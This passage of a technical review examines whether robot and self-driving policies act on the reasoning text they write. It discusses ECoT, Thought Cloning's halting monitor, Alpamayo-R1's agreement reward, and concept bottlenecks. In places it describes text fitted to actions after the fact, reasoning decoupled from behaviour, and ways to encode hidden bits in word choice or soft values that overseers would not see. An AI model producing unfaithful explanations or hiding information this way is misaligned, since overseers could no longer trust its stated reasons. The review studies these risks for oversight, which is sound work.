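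A second comparison, *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026), added thirteen encoders, one at a time, to a robot model that predicts future video and actions together. Under changed cameras, backgrounds and other conditions, the model succeeded in 74.7% of trials without an added encoder, 84.0% with DINOv3 and 83.1% with SigLIP 2. The 0.9-point gap between the two encoders is weak evidence that DINOv3 is better, because the reported spread of 0.4 points covers repeated tests but not repeated training. DINOv3 did better when the camera moved (64.2% against 60.7%), and SigLIP 2 did better when the changes affected the robot (85.0% against 82.5%). Using both encoders raised success 1.8 points above DINOv3 alone, which suggests that they retain partly different information. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, describes combining the two kinds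 of encoder as increasingly common.

These comparisons help someone choose an encoder, but they don't isolate the effect of language, because public encoders also differ in their training images and methods. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with the same architecture on the same ten million images, and the two did about equally well on general image classification. The study didn't cover robot control. Repeating the experiment there would show how much of the difference in position error comes from captions.

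## Robot policies trained on reasoning text that they need not produce when acting

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Engineers fine-tune this network on recordings of robots controlled by people. The simplest VLAs turn movements into tokens, so the network outputs an arm movement the same way it outputs a word.

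VLAs of this kind learn by imitation rather than from imagined rollouts, and they have no world model that learns to predict observations or rewards. When a VLA writes that it will put the carrot in the pot, unlike Somniloquy, it has no imagined rollout to translate. Another difference is that the action loss changes the whole network in a simple VLA, whereas a Dreamer actor's gradients can't change the latent state it reads.

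Some VLAs write a passage of reasoning before they move. According to *Do What You Say* (2025), they train on a weighted sum of two losses,

L = λ_text · L_text + λ_act · L_act,

where L_text covers the reasoning and L_act the actions. This resembles the joint objective for a world model and a translator, L_world + β · L_trans. But a VLA's actions come after the text in the same sequence, so the network can read the text when it chooses them. Somniloquy's actor never receives the translator's output.

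### Why reasoning text helps

Producing reasoning text takes time, so Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, looked for ways to keep its benefits without having the policy produce it when acting. They started from embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), in which the policy writes a plan, the current subtask, the direction to move and the positions of objects before it acts. Pretrained models annotated the demonstrations with this text. These models take the narrator's place, but they can make mistakes that a program reading the simulator's true state would not.

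Chen and colleagues considered three reasons why the text might help. Learning to write it may improve the network's representations, because the network has to find the carrot before it can write where the carrot is. The text may also make the task easier to learn in stages, since turning "move left" into a movement is simpler than working out the movement from an image. Or the extra tokens may just give the network more computation before it acts. To separate these effects, they trained several variants, which they call ECoT-Lite:

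- Reasoning pretraining: the network first learns only to write the reasoning, and then only to act.
- Reasoning co-training: half of each training batch asks for reasoning and the other half for actions.
- Reasoning dropout: the network learns to write the reasoning and then the action, but some training examples leave the reasoning out.
- Scaffolding: the reasoning appears before the action in some training examples, but the network isn't trained to write it.
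- Filler tokens: 100, 200 or 300 meaningless tokens come before the action, both in training and in use.

They tested all of these on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a frying pan on a stove, with 13,500 trials per policy. They then tested the most promising ones on a real robot arm, in tasks based on the BridgeData V2 dataset, with 444 trials in total.

| Policy | Text written when acting | LIBERO-90 success | Real-robot success |
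| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ECoT | reasoning | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | none | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pretraining | none | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | none | 70.3% | not tested |
| Reasoning co-training | none | 69.3% | not tested |
| Standard VLA, no reasoning data | none | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Filler tokens | filler | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |

In simulation, the dropout policy got almost all the benefit of ECoT without generating any reasoning text, so the benefit must come from how training changed the network. Extra computation doesn't explain it, since filler tokens made the policy worse, though Chen and colleagues tested this only on a small model with about a billion parameters.

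Four of the policies form a rough two-by-two experiment.

| LIBERO-90 success | Not trained to write the text | Trained to write the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions can't read the text in training | 67.4% (standard) | 69.3% (co-training) |
| Actions can read the text in training | 70.3% (scaffolding) | 76.4% (dropout) |

Training the network to generate the text adds 1.9 points alone, and conditioning the actions on the text adds 2.9. Doing both adds 9.0, well over the sum of the separate gains. The comparison isn't exact, because co-training also fills half of each batch with examples that have no actions. The standard errors of 0.4 points account for variation across trials but not across training runs. Still, the pattern supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning to generate the text improves the representations, and that conditioning the actions on it teaches the policy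 to use them.

Co-training is the variant closest to Somniloquy's language loss, because it adds a text loss to a shared network and the network predicts actions without reading the text. It also helped least of the four variants that used reasoning data. Chen and colleagues suspect that by the time the network has learned good features for reasoning, it has already learned to predict actions from worse features that overlap little with them. That would be a real case of the two-copies problem. They didn't look inside the network to check, and they suggest that more reasoning data might force the two tasks to share more features.

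Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out agents also learned text and actions together, and the text had a large effect on their behaviour. One possible reason is that they rarely earned any reward at first, so the language loss could shape their memory before they had learned a stable policy, whereas a VLA has correct actions to imitate from the start. Their agents also predicted text and chose actions from the same memory vector at the same moment, not in separate examples.

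On the real robot, writing the reasoning text did help. Full ECoT beat the dropout policy by 17 points (standard error about 6). The dropout policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. For example, when the target stood high up, ECoT succeeded in 58% of trials and the dropout policy in 25%. Chen and colleagues think that LIBERO's reasoning texts vary so little that the network can memorise their content, which is harder with more varied tasks. Pretraining kept more of the benefit on the real robot than dropout, but with about 111 trials per policy, the 9-point difference could be chance.

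The policies that produce no reasoning text when acting choose three to four actions per second, while ECoT chooses about one. The ECoT figure comes from optimised code on a faster GPU, so the true gap is larger. On the same hardware without the optimisation, ECoT chooses 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second. Designers therefore have a strong practical reason to train a robot on reasoning text and then switch the text off, which leaves an overseer without any reasoning text to read.

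### When the text adds nothing to the images

Training on text doesn't always help. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction*, trained a language model to predict the next three or four steps from a video of someone working towards a goal, such as assembling a sofa. The model plans steps for a person and doesn't control a robot. A plan counts as a success only if every step is right.

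Zhang and colleagues tested an auxiliary task in which the model, given the video and the upcoming steps, had to describe the objects after each step, for example that the cover is now stretched over the sofa. The model got 29.2% of three-step plans right with this task and 29.1% without it. For four-step plans, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 19.5% when the task was added, so they left it out of the final system.

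The source of the descriptions probably explains much of this. Another language model wrote them from the names of the steps and the goal, without access to the video. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because vision-language models often fail to recognise the physical state of objects. The planner received the same step names as input, so it could predict most of the description without using the video. The loss therefore gave it little reward for extracting new information from the images. Zhang and colleagues' other auxiliary tasks, including inferring the person's goal from the video, raised success from 27.7% to 29.1% for three steps and from 19.2% to 20.5% for four.

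### Keeping the action module's gradient out of the language network

In Chen and colleagues' variants, the action loss changes the whole network. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) block part of that influence in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. They start from π0, an earlier VLA with a separate, smaller module called an action expert. The action expert is much faster than writing movements as tokens, which takes about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement. But it begins with random weights, and they found that its gradient damages what the pretrained language network (the backbone) has learned. In one test, they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

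Their remedy uses the loss

L = L_tokens + α · ‖ω − a − f(ã)‖².

L_tokens trains the backbone to predict text and tokenised robot actions. The other term trains the action expert f, which receives ã, a mixture of the recorded movement a and random noise ω, and learns to predict ω − a. When the robot acts, f turns pure noise into a movement over a few steps.

The expert attends to the backbone by comparing its own queries with the backbone's keys and taking a weighted average of the backbone's values. Driess and colleagues put a stop-gradient on those keys and values, so the backbone learns only from L_tokens, whose data includes image captions, questions about images, and descriptions of what a robot should do next.

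This stop-gradient blocks a different module from the one in Somniloquy's comparison version.

| System | What shapes the representation | What reads it without changing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somniloquy with a stop-gradient | world-model losses | translator and actor |
| Somniloquy, default | world-model losses and translation loss | actor |
| Knowledge insulation | text and tokenised actions | action expert |

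Driess and colleagues use a stop-gradient to keep the policy's gradients from changing a representation shaped by language. Their design is therefore closer to the default Somniloquy than to a variant with a stop-gradient before the translator, which keeps language gradients from changing the representation.

Driess and colleagues say that blocking the expert's gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. When they froze the pretrained backbone completely, the robot never succeeded at folding shirts. Dreamer's world model trains on the agent's own experience, so it should suit control far better than a frozen web model. But it isn't trained to predict the actor's actions, and Somniloquy's translator learns to predict them only when the narrator mentions them.

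The method did best on a task where the robot had to open a drawer and put the requested objects in it, in places it had never seen. Without the stop-gradient, the robot had trouble following the instructions. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, the method had no clear advantage, scoring 0.55 against π0's 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. Training on captions and other image-text data also let the version without a stop-gradient follow instructions well in some tests, so the stop-gradient isn't the only way to protect the backbone.

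These results concern instructions, which the robot receives as input. Driess and colleagues don't test whether the text the backbone can write matches what the action expert responds to, so the two-copies problem could arise here too. They note that the robot still sometimes ignores its instructions, probably because the images in the training data often made the right action obvious.

### Text produced on request

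Without text, the dropout policy acts quickly, using only the image and the instruction. An overseer who wants an explanation can turn the reasoning on, but the explanation then comes from a separate run of the network, and nothing in training requires it to agree with the earlier action.

Chen and colleagues' real-robot examples show that a robot's reasoning text may not explain its actions. In three tasks, the robot failed with its reasoning turned off and succeeded with it on. In two of them, the written reasoning correctly located an unfamiliar object. An overseer who requested that text to explain a failed attempt would read an accurate description of the object's position that had played no part in the movement. The examples also include tasks that the robot completed even though its reasoning contained wrong or invented details.

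As with the two-copies agent, agreement between text and movement wouldn't be enough to show that the text describes what determines the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give a stricter criterion: overwriting a step of the reasoning text should change the action accordingly.

### Changing the text before the robot moves

Two studies from 2026 did this with DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short passage and then outputs a chunk of ten actions. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the passage before the policy chose its actions. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with each kind of replacement.

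| Text the policy received | Success | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Correct text | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state inverted ("holding" to "not holding") | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims changed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Intended action inverted ("grasp" to "release") | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
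| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, and with 100 episodes the true effects could be as large as about 10 points. The gripper commands did change, but not in the way the text would suggest, since inverting "grasp" and "release" changed them less often than gibberish did. Some of these changes may also be indirect. Once an edit has moved the arm slightly, later commands may differ only because the robot is in a different position from the original run.

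Karnik and colleagues also compared unedited text with the robot's movements. About 81% of the passages stated an intention to grasp or release something. In 9.0% of those cases the gripper then moved as stated, in 14.9% it moved the opposite way, and in the rest it moved no more than 2 mm. Many of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, since a robot still reaching for a cup can correctly write that it intends to grasp it. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the text stated an intention to release, the gripper closed on 23.7% of chunks and opened on 8.7%.

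Better text didn't produce a better robot either. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate network to detect when a passage was going wrong and steer the choice of words. Another AI model judged the results. Correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but success over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. (Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model they tested in the same way, did respond to corrected text.)

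In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in the same robot policy. They used LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks take place in one scene, so the robot can't tell from the image whether it should turn on the stove or move the wine bottle. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

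| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the policy from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction, but in the final row its reasoning text named the right object. That text raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks. So the policy acts on object names in its reasoning, but it also acts on the instruction, since correct reasoning restored only part of the success lost to the wrong instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a remaining gap of 5 to 15 points and found a gap of 38. Some of that gap may come from their method of inserting text, whose effect on success they didn't measure.

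They also watched five episodes in which the robot was correctly instructed to turn on the stove but the reasoning was swapped. In the two failures, the reasoning mentioned cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot moved toward it. In the three successes, the reasoning mentioned objects that weren't in the scene. Five episodes are very few, but they suggest that the policy follows the instruction when it can't find the objects mentioned in the reasoning.

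The difference between the two studies probably comes largely from the tasks. In LIBERO's three other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, Trinh and colleagues' swaps reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small. The results may not be fully compatible, though. Averaged equally over all four groups, the swaps reduced success by about 8 points, while Karnik and colleagues' interval for changed object names runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Karnik and colleagues also used a version of the benchmark with altered lighting, textures and distracting objects, and made different edits.

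Removing the text and changing it also test different things. DeepThinkVLA can do most tasks without the text, because the image and the instruction already contain what it needs. But text that contradicts the instruction can still redirect the arm. An overseer who tested only removal would wrongly conclude that the text has no influence.

These edits also do not reach the network's internal representation. A policy that ignores the written words "not holding" may still depend heavily on its own internal record of whether it is holding the cup, which it can get from the camera. Such dependence would fit Chen and colleagues' simulation results, where training on the text had already given the network most of what it needed. Testing this would require editing the internal record while leaving the text unchanged, which neither study did.

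How much the text matters also varies between policies. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment on another robot policy, GraspVLA, that paired its reasoning with instructions for a different task. The robot performed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never performed the instructed task.

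## Agents built so that actions depend on the text

DeepThinkVLA acted on its reasoning text when the scene left the goal unclear, but otherwise mostly did not need it. Some designers have tried to build this dependence into the agent. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) splits the agent into two networks. At each step, an upper network writes a short sentence, called a thought, and a lower network reads it and chooses an action.

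### A network that writes and a network that acts

The agent learns by imitating demonstrations that pair every action a with a thought th. With m for the mission and o for the observations, the loss at step t is

L = −α · log π_upper(thₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, th₁…thₜ₋₁) − log π_lower(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thₜ),

where α = 2. The upper network learns to write the demonstrator's thought, and the lower network learns to choose the demonstrator's action.

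Hu and Clune used the hardest level of BabyAI, a maze of nine rooms in which the agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. They translated the internal plan of BabyAI's built-in solver into sentences such as "open red door to explore" and recorded a million episodes, adding some random thoughts and actions as noise. Whereas Somniloquy's narration comes from the state of the world, these sentences come from the state of the program that chose the actions, so apart from the noise they give its actual reasons.

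| Agent | Parameters | Success on unseen levels (five runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5M | 96.2% ± 0.8 |
| Imitates actions only | 20.6M | 91.2% ± 0.9 |
| Imitates actions only, larger, twice as many episodes | 83.9M | 92.7% ± 1.0 |
| Thought Cloning without the thought loss | 82.5M | 65.5% ± 12.4 |

The agent in the last row has almost the same architecture, but its upper network passes on raw scores instead of words, and only the action loss trains it. The 31-point gap probably overstates the value of the thoughts, because this agent also did much worse than a plain imitator a quarter of its size. The design seems hard to train without the thought loss. The lead of 3.5 points over the larger imitator is a safer estimate of that value.

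Thought Cloning's lead over the plain imitator grew on levels harder than those in training. When Hu and Clune replaced the upper network's thoughts with the solver's on these levels, the agent succeeded almost every time. The observations hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come through the text, which is good evidence that the lower network uses correct thoughts.

An early version of the agent, whose lower network had trained only on the solver's thoughts, also followed wrong thoughts. In one test the upper network wrongly wrote that the agent should pick up a blue box, and the agent kept trying from step 53 until the episode ended at step 2,880. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the upper network's own during training. But the demonstrated actions stayed the same, so whenever the upper network wrote a wrong thought, the lower network could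 reduce its loss by ignoring it. The change that taught the agent to recover from mistakes may therefore also have taught it to ignore the text. The test with the solver's thoughts can't detect this, because those thoughts are correct.

### Declared actions and halted plans

Hu and Clune also measured the fraction of the agent's non-navigation actions, such as picking up an object or opening a door, that its thoughts declared beforehand. The score was near perfect at every level of difficulty, including levels far outside the training distribution.

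They then had a monitor stop the agent as soon as a thought declared a forbidden action. In separate tests they forbade touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the very object that the mission asked for. The monitor prevented almost all of these actions, and the agent needed no retraining. (The reported measure is the share of episodes in which the forbidden action happened, so a monitor that halted every episode would also score perfectly.)

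Neither result shows that the thought determines the action. The lower network receives the mission and all the observations, which is nearly everything the upper network uses to write the thought. If the solver's plan can be worked out from the mission and the observations, then

I(aₜ ; thₜ | m, o₁…oₜ) = 0.

The thought adds nothing to what the lower network could already infer about the correct action. A large enough lower network could reach the minimum loss without reading the thoughts, and its actions would still match them because both networks imitate the same solver. This is the two-copies problem again, with one copy of the plan in each network. Reading the plan is evidently easier for the lower network than computing it, but the architecture doesn't ensure that the network will keep relying on what it reads.

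Agreement between the upper network's text and the lower network's plans is enough for halting the agent, since the monitor only has to be warned in time. But that agreement could later break down if someone continued to train the lower network by rewarding finished missions. The lower network could then change its plans while the upper network kept writing the old ones.

Withholding the mission from the lower network would partly prevent it from bypassing the thought. Its observations would still include the red key and the blue ball, but it would need the thought to determine which to fetch.

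Thought Cloning's training doesn't push its two networks to develop a private code. The upper network passes sampled words to the lower one, and gradients can't flow through the sampling, so the action loss never changes how the agent writes.

### Explanation and rationalisation in self-driving cars

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on what influenced the controller, from rationalisations, which justify the behaviour afterwards. An onlooker could write a rationalisation from the road and the car's movements alone.

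The controller computed an attention map, a set of weights over regions of the camera image, before setting the car's acceleration and course. The text generator also had an attention map, and in one version, training penalised the KL divergence between the two maps so that the text would draw on the same parts of the scene as the controller. Similar maps do not ensure that the two networks use the same information, because both can attend to a pedestrian while one estimates her speed and the other only classifies her as a pedestrian. People wrote the reference sentences after watching recordings of other people's driving, so these sentences were also rationalisations in a sense.

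In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that a driving model could report a red light and still accelerate. Their model, which drives in the CARLA simulator, first writes a comment on what the car should do next and why, then outputs a path and a speed.

Renz and colleagues noticed a flaw in the usual way of teaching a driving model to follow language. If someone labels recorded drives with instructions afterwards, every instruction matches what the driver did, and the model can usually work that out from the images alone. It can then learn the right action without reading the instruction. To prevent this, they simulated several futures for the same moment, in which the car speeds up, changes lane, or drives into a traffic cone. The image is the same each time, so the model has to use the instruction to choose which path to output. They call this task action dreaming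 because the car never carries out these paths.

In scenes from a town excluded from training, the predicted path matched the instruction in 73% of cases. A version limited to the simulator's standard navigation commands managed about 25% (the paper's text gives 28%, but the average in its table is 24.5%). This baseline passed 56% of the speed-up tests but only 3% of the lane-change tests. A car that ignores the instruction still passes a speed-up test if it was about to accelerate anyway, so the average includes many passes that happened by chance.

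Action dreaming shows that outside instructions can change the path, but not that the model's own comments do. Switching the comments off lowered the driving score from 85.1 to 84.4, which is within the variation between training runs. Training on comments and questions about the scene made no difference to driving either, since the model scored 84.4 with both and 84.7 with no language tasks. Chen and colleagues' robot policy likewise gained only a little from reasoning co-training. One could apply the dreaming method to the comments by replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with "accelerate because the light is green" and checking whether the path changes.

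A car that follows altered text will also follow dangerous instructions. Renz and colleagues address this with a flag in the prompt. When the flag is on, the model outputs whatever path the instruction describes. When it is off, the model has to assess whether the instruction is safe and refuse it if not. A household robot whose route depended on its text would need a similar safeguard against anyone who could edit that text.

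### Rewarding agreement between text and path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from NVIDIA that is trained to keep its text consistent with the path it predicts. The model reads camera images and the car's recent movements, writes a short passage that links a driving decision to its causes, and then predicts the car's path for about the next six seconds. It first learns to imitate 700,000 labelled video segments. Reinforcement learning then rewards the quality of the reasoning, its agreement with the path, and the quality of the path.

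To score agreement, a program converts the predicted path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the intended behaviour it extracts from the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. It is also 0 if the program can't extract a decision from the text, so the model can't avoid the test by being vague.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

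| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement | Average path error | Close encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows why it is risky to judge a model by its explanations. Rewarding better reasoning raised the grade by almost half but made the text a worse guide to what the car would do. Adding the agreement reward reversed this.

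The path may still not depend on the text. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the module that produces Alpamayo's path attends to everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's past movements and the reasoning. The reinforcement learning also works on paths written as tokens, but the deployed car uses a separate action expert to produce its path, so text that agrees with the token path may not agree with the path the car follows.

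### Faithful text or text fitted to the action

An agreement reward can give the same score to cars that work in quite different ways. Suppose three cars brake at a crossing, and each has written "stop for the pedestrian".

| How the car works | Agreement reward | If someone edits the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It writes the sentence and brakes because of it | 1 | The path changes |
| It derives the sentence and the braking separately from the images | 1 | The path stays the same |
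| It settles on braking and then writes a sentence to fit | 1 | The path stays the same |

The third car is possible even though its text comes before its path. The network has already processed the images when it starts generating the text, and its internal state may contain a good forecast of the path it will output.

The reward also checks only the manoeuvre, not the reason for it, so "stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the red light" score the same if the car stops. A separate grader does assess the stated causes, but it compares them with reference text in the dataset. People or GPT-5 wrote those references after seeing what the driver did in the following seconds. They included only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, which excludes later events. The references are still an onlooker's account of somebody else's driving, and no term in the reward measures what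 influenced the model itself.

Some evidence suggests that the agreement reward changed the driving rather than only fitting the text to it. When NVIDIA added the reward, path error fell from 2.19 to 1.92 metres, while the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5. If the model had only rewritten its sentences, its paths shouldn't have improved. The most likely explanation is that the grader kept the text close to the reference and the agreement reward then brought the path closer to the text. That would make the text a better forecast of the manoeuvre, which is useful to an overseer, even if the model still used the images to produce the path and the text separately.

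A test of a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, points to that separation. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with passages that prescribed incompatible behaviours, and the predicted path didn't change, whichever of the other inputs they masked. They did this on only one scene. Karnik and colleagues found that the same model responds to corrected text, so the path may follow the text in some situations and not in others.

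In their main experiment, Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Across models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the predicted paths (r = −0.1). They conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but 13 models are too few to establish this, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. A comparison between models also can't show whether any one model's path depends on its text.

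Chembu and colleagues' result on training is more troubling for agreement rewards. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model with the same language backbone, and 45.8% for guessing. They attribute the gap to rewards that tie reasoning to the paths in the training data, because models whose rewards graded answers independently of the path lost much less accuracy. The evidence comes from four pairs of models, and answers that their program couldn't parse were counted as wrong, so part of the loss may be due to formatting.

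A better reward would have to depend on what happens when the text changes. Foutter and colleagues compared several rewards for a driving planner. One favors reasoning that makes the action predictable, and all three cars in the table could receive it. Another directly tests whether the action depends on the reasoning by swapping in reasoning from other examples. Their own method uses a learned critic to score faithfulness. It is more flexible, but the planner may learn to exploit the critic's errors, as a policy can exploit errors in Somniloquy's translator.

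Testing whether the stated reasons caused an action requires changing the scene as well as the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that removes the object cited in the reasoning from the camera image, then has the model generate new reasoning and a new plan. If the model cited a pedestrian as its reason for braking and the car still brakes at the same point after she is removed, she was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.

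Another approach is to improve the reference text. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes both the path and the explanation from a rule-based planner. The driving model learns to write reasoning drawn from the planner's record of active constraints, safety checks and scores. As in Thought Cloning, the references are faithful to the demonstrator. The paper calls this reasoning "action-bearing by construction", which is true of the planner, but the network that imitates it can still learn to predict the path from the images and learn to write the explanation separately.

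### Letting the policy see only the description

The strict solution is to remove every other input. In a bottleneck policy, one network turns the observation x into a list of described facts c = g(x), and the policy chooses its action from c alone. Any two situations with the same description therefore lead to the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. If the list doesn't mention the hallway light, the light can affect the agent's route only by changing something the list does mention. The policy can still ignore facts that are on the list, such as an entry for the carpet. An experimenter can test for this by changing that entry and checking whether the policy's output changes, without having to search the latent state for other copies of the same information.

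Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied the idea for image classification in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One network predicts attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and a second predicts the species from those attributes. If a person corrects a wrong attribute, the species prediction updates. The loss in accuracy depended on how well the attributes covered the task. The bottleneck models graded arthritis from knee X-rays about as well as an ordinary network. On birds, an ordinary network was wrong about 18% of the time. The bottleneck model was wrong about 20% of the time when both parts trained together, and about 24% when the second part trained separately on the true attributes.

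Part of the advantage of joint training may come from extra information leaking through the attribute values. The attributes in these models are usually soft values, meaning probabilities rather than yes or no. Suppose the household robot's list has an entry for the hallway door, and the overseer sees "open" whenever the value is above 0.5. The first network could output 0.97 when the door is open and the hallway is lit, and 0.93 when it is open and dark. The overseer reads "open" both times, but the policy receives different values and can choose a different route for each. If the hallway is dark half the time, this encoding adds only about 0.02 nats to the average loss for describing the door, compared with always outputting 0.97. Joint training will favor the encoding if the extra reward from knowing about the light outweighs that added loss.

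Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that soft values leak information even if the first network never trains on the final task. In one test, the only two concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For all other digits, the true answer to both is no, so these answers don't help predict whether the digit is odd or even. A second network could still predict this from the soft values better than chance, because an image's slight resemblance to a 4 or a 5 helps indicate which digit it is.

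Rounding the values to yes or no closes this channel, but the policy then loses the information that leaked through it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage partly to concept lists that omit facts the task needs. They use yes-or-no values and recover accuracy by predicting the concepts jointly, so that the model can represent how they depend on one another, and by adding a side channel of unnamed variables. Because the side channel keeps the undescribed information in a known place, one can measure how much the prediction relies on it. But it is also a bypass, like the one in Thought Cloning's lower network.

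*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing agents whose policies take as input only named properties of objects and relations between them. These agents played several Atari games about as well as ordinary deep networks. In Pong, the readable policy revealed that the agent had learned a shortcut, positioning its paddle based on the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the ball, rather than on the ball itself. The designers could then remove the opponent's position from the inputs and train an agent that had to rely on the ball.

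Atari games suit agents that act on a text description, because a short list of objects and positions covers nearly everything that matters. The approach is poorly suited to holding a wine glass, because a sentence leaves out the details of the grip. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes a compromise for driving, in which a separate reasoner may state only checkable facts about the scene. The paper measures how much those facts change the paths a fixed planner proposes. The planner has its own view of the road, so the text doesn't have to contain everything it needs, but this also means the planner's choices may not depend on the text.

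Sentences can carry less hidden information than soft values because words are discrete, but they can still carry some. If a writer chooses between two synonyms at ten places in a paragraph, those choices can encode ten bits that no reader would notice. Thought Cloning's training doesn't reward its upper network for hiding information this way. A model like Alpamayo-R1 might learn to do so, because its reward trains the words and the path together. One safeguard would be to have another model paraphrase the text before the policy reads it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their descriptions of activations.

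With a language bottleneck, Somniloquy's actor would receive only the translator's sentence, not h or z, so the robot could not act on anything the sentence left out. If the translator had learned to write "the hallway is clear" whenever the door is open, the robot would walk into the toy box even though its world model had represented the box.
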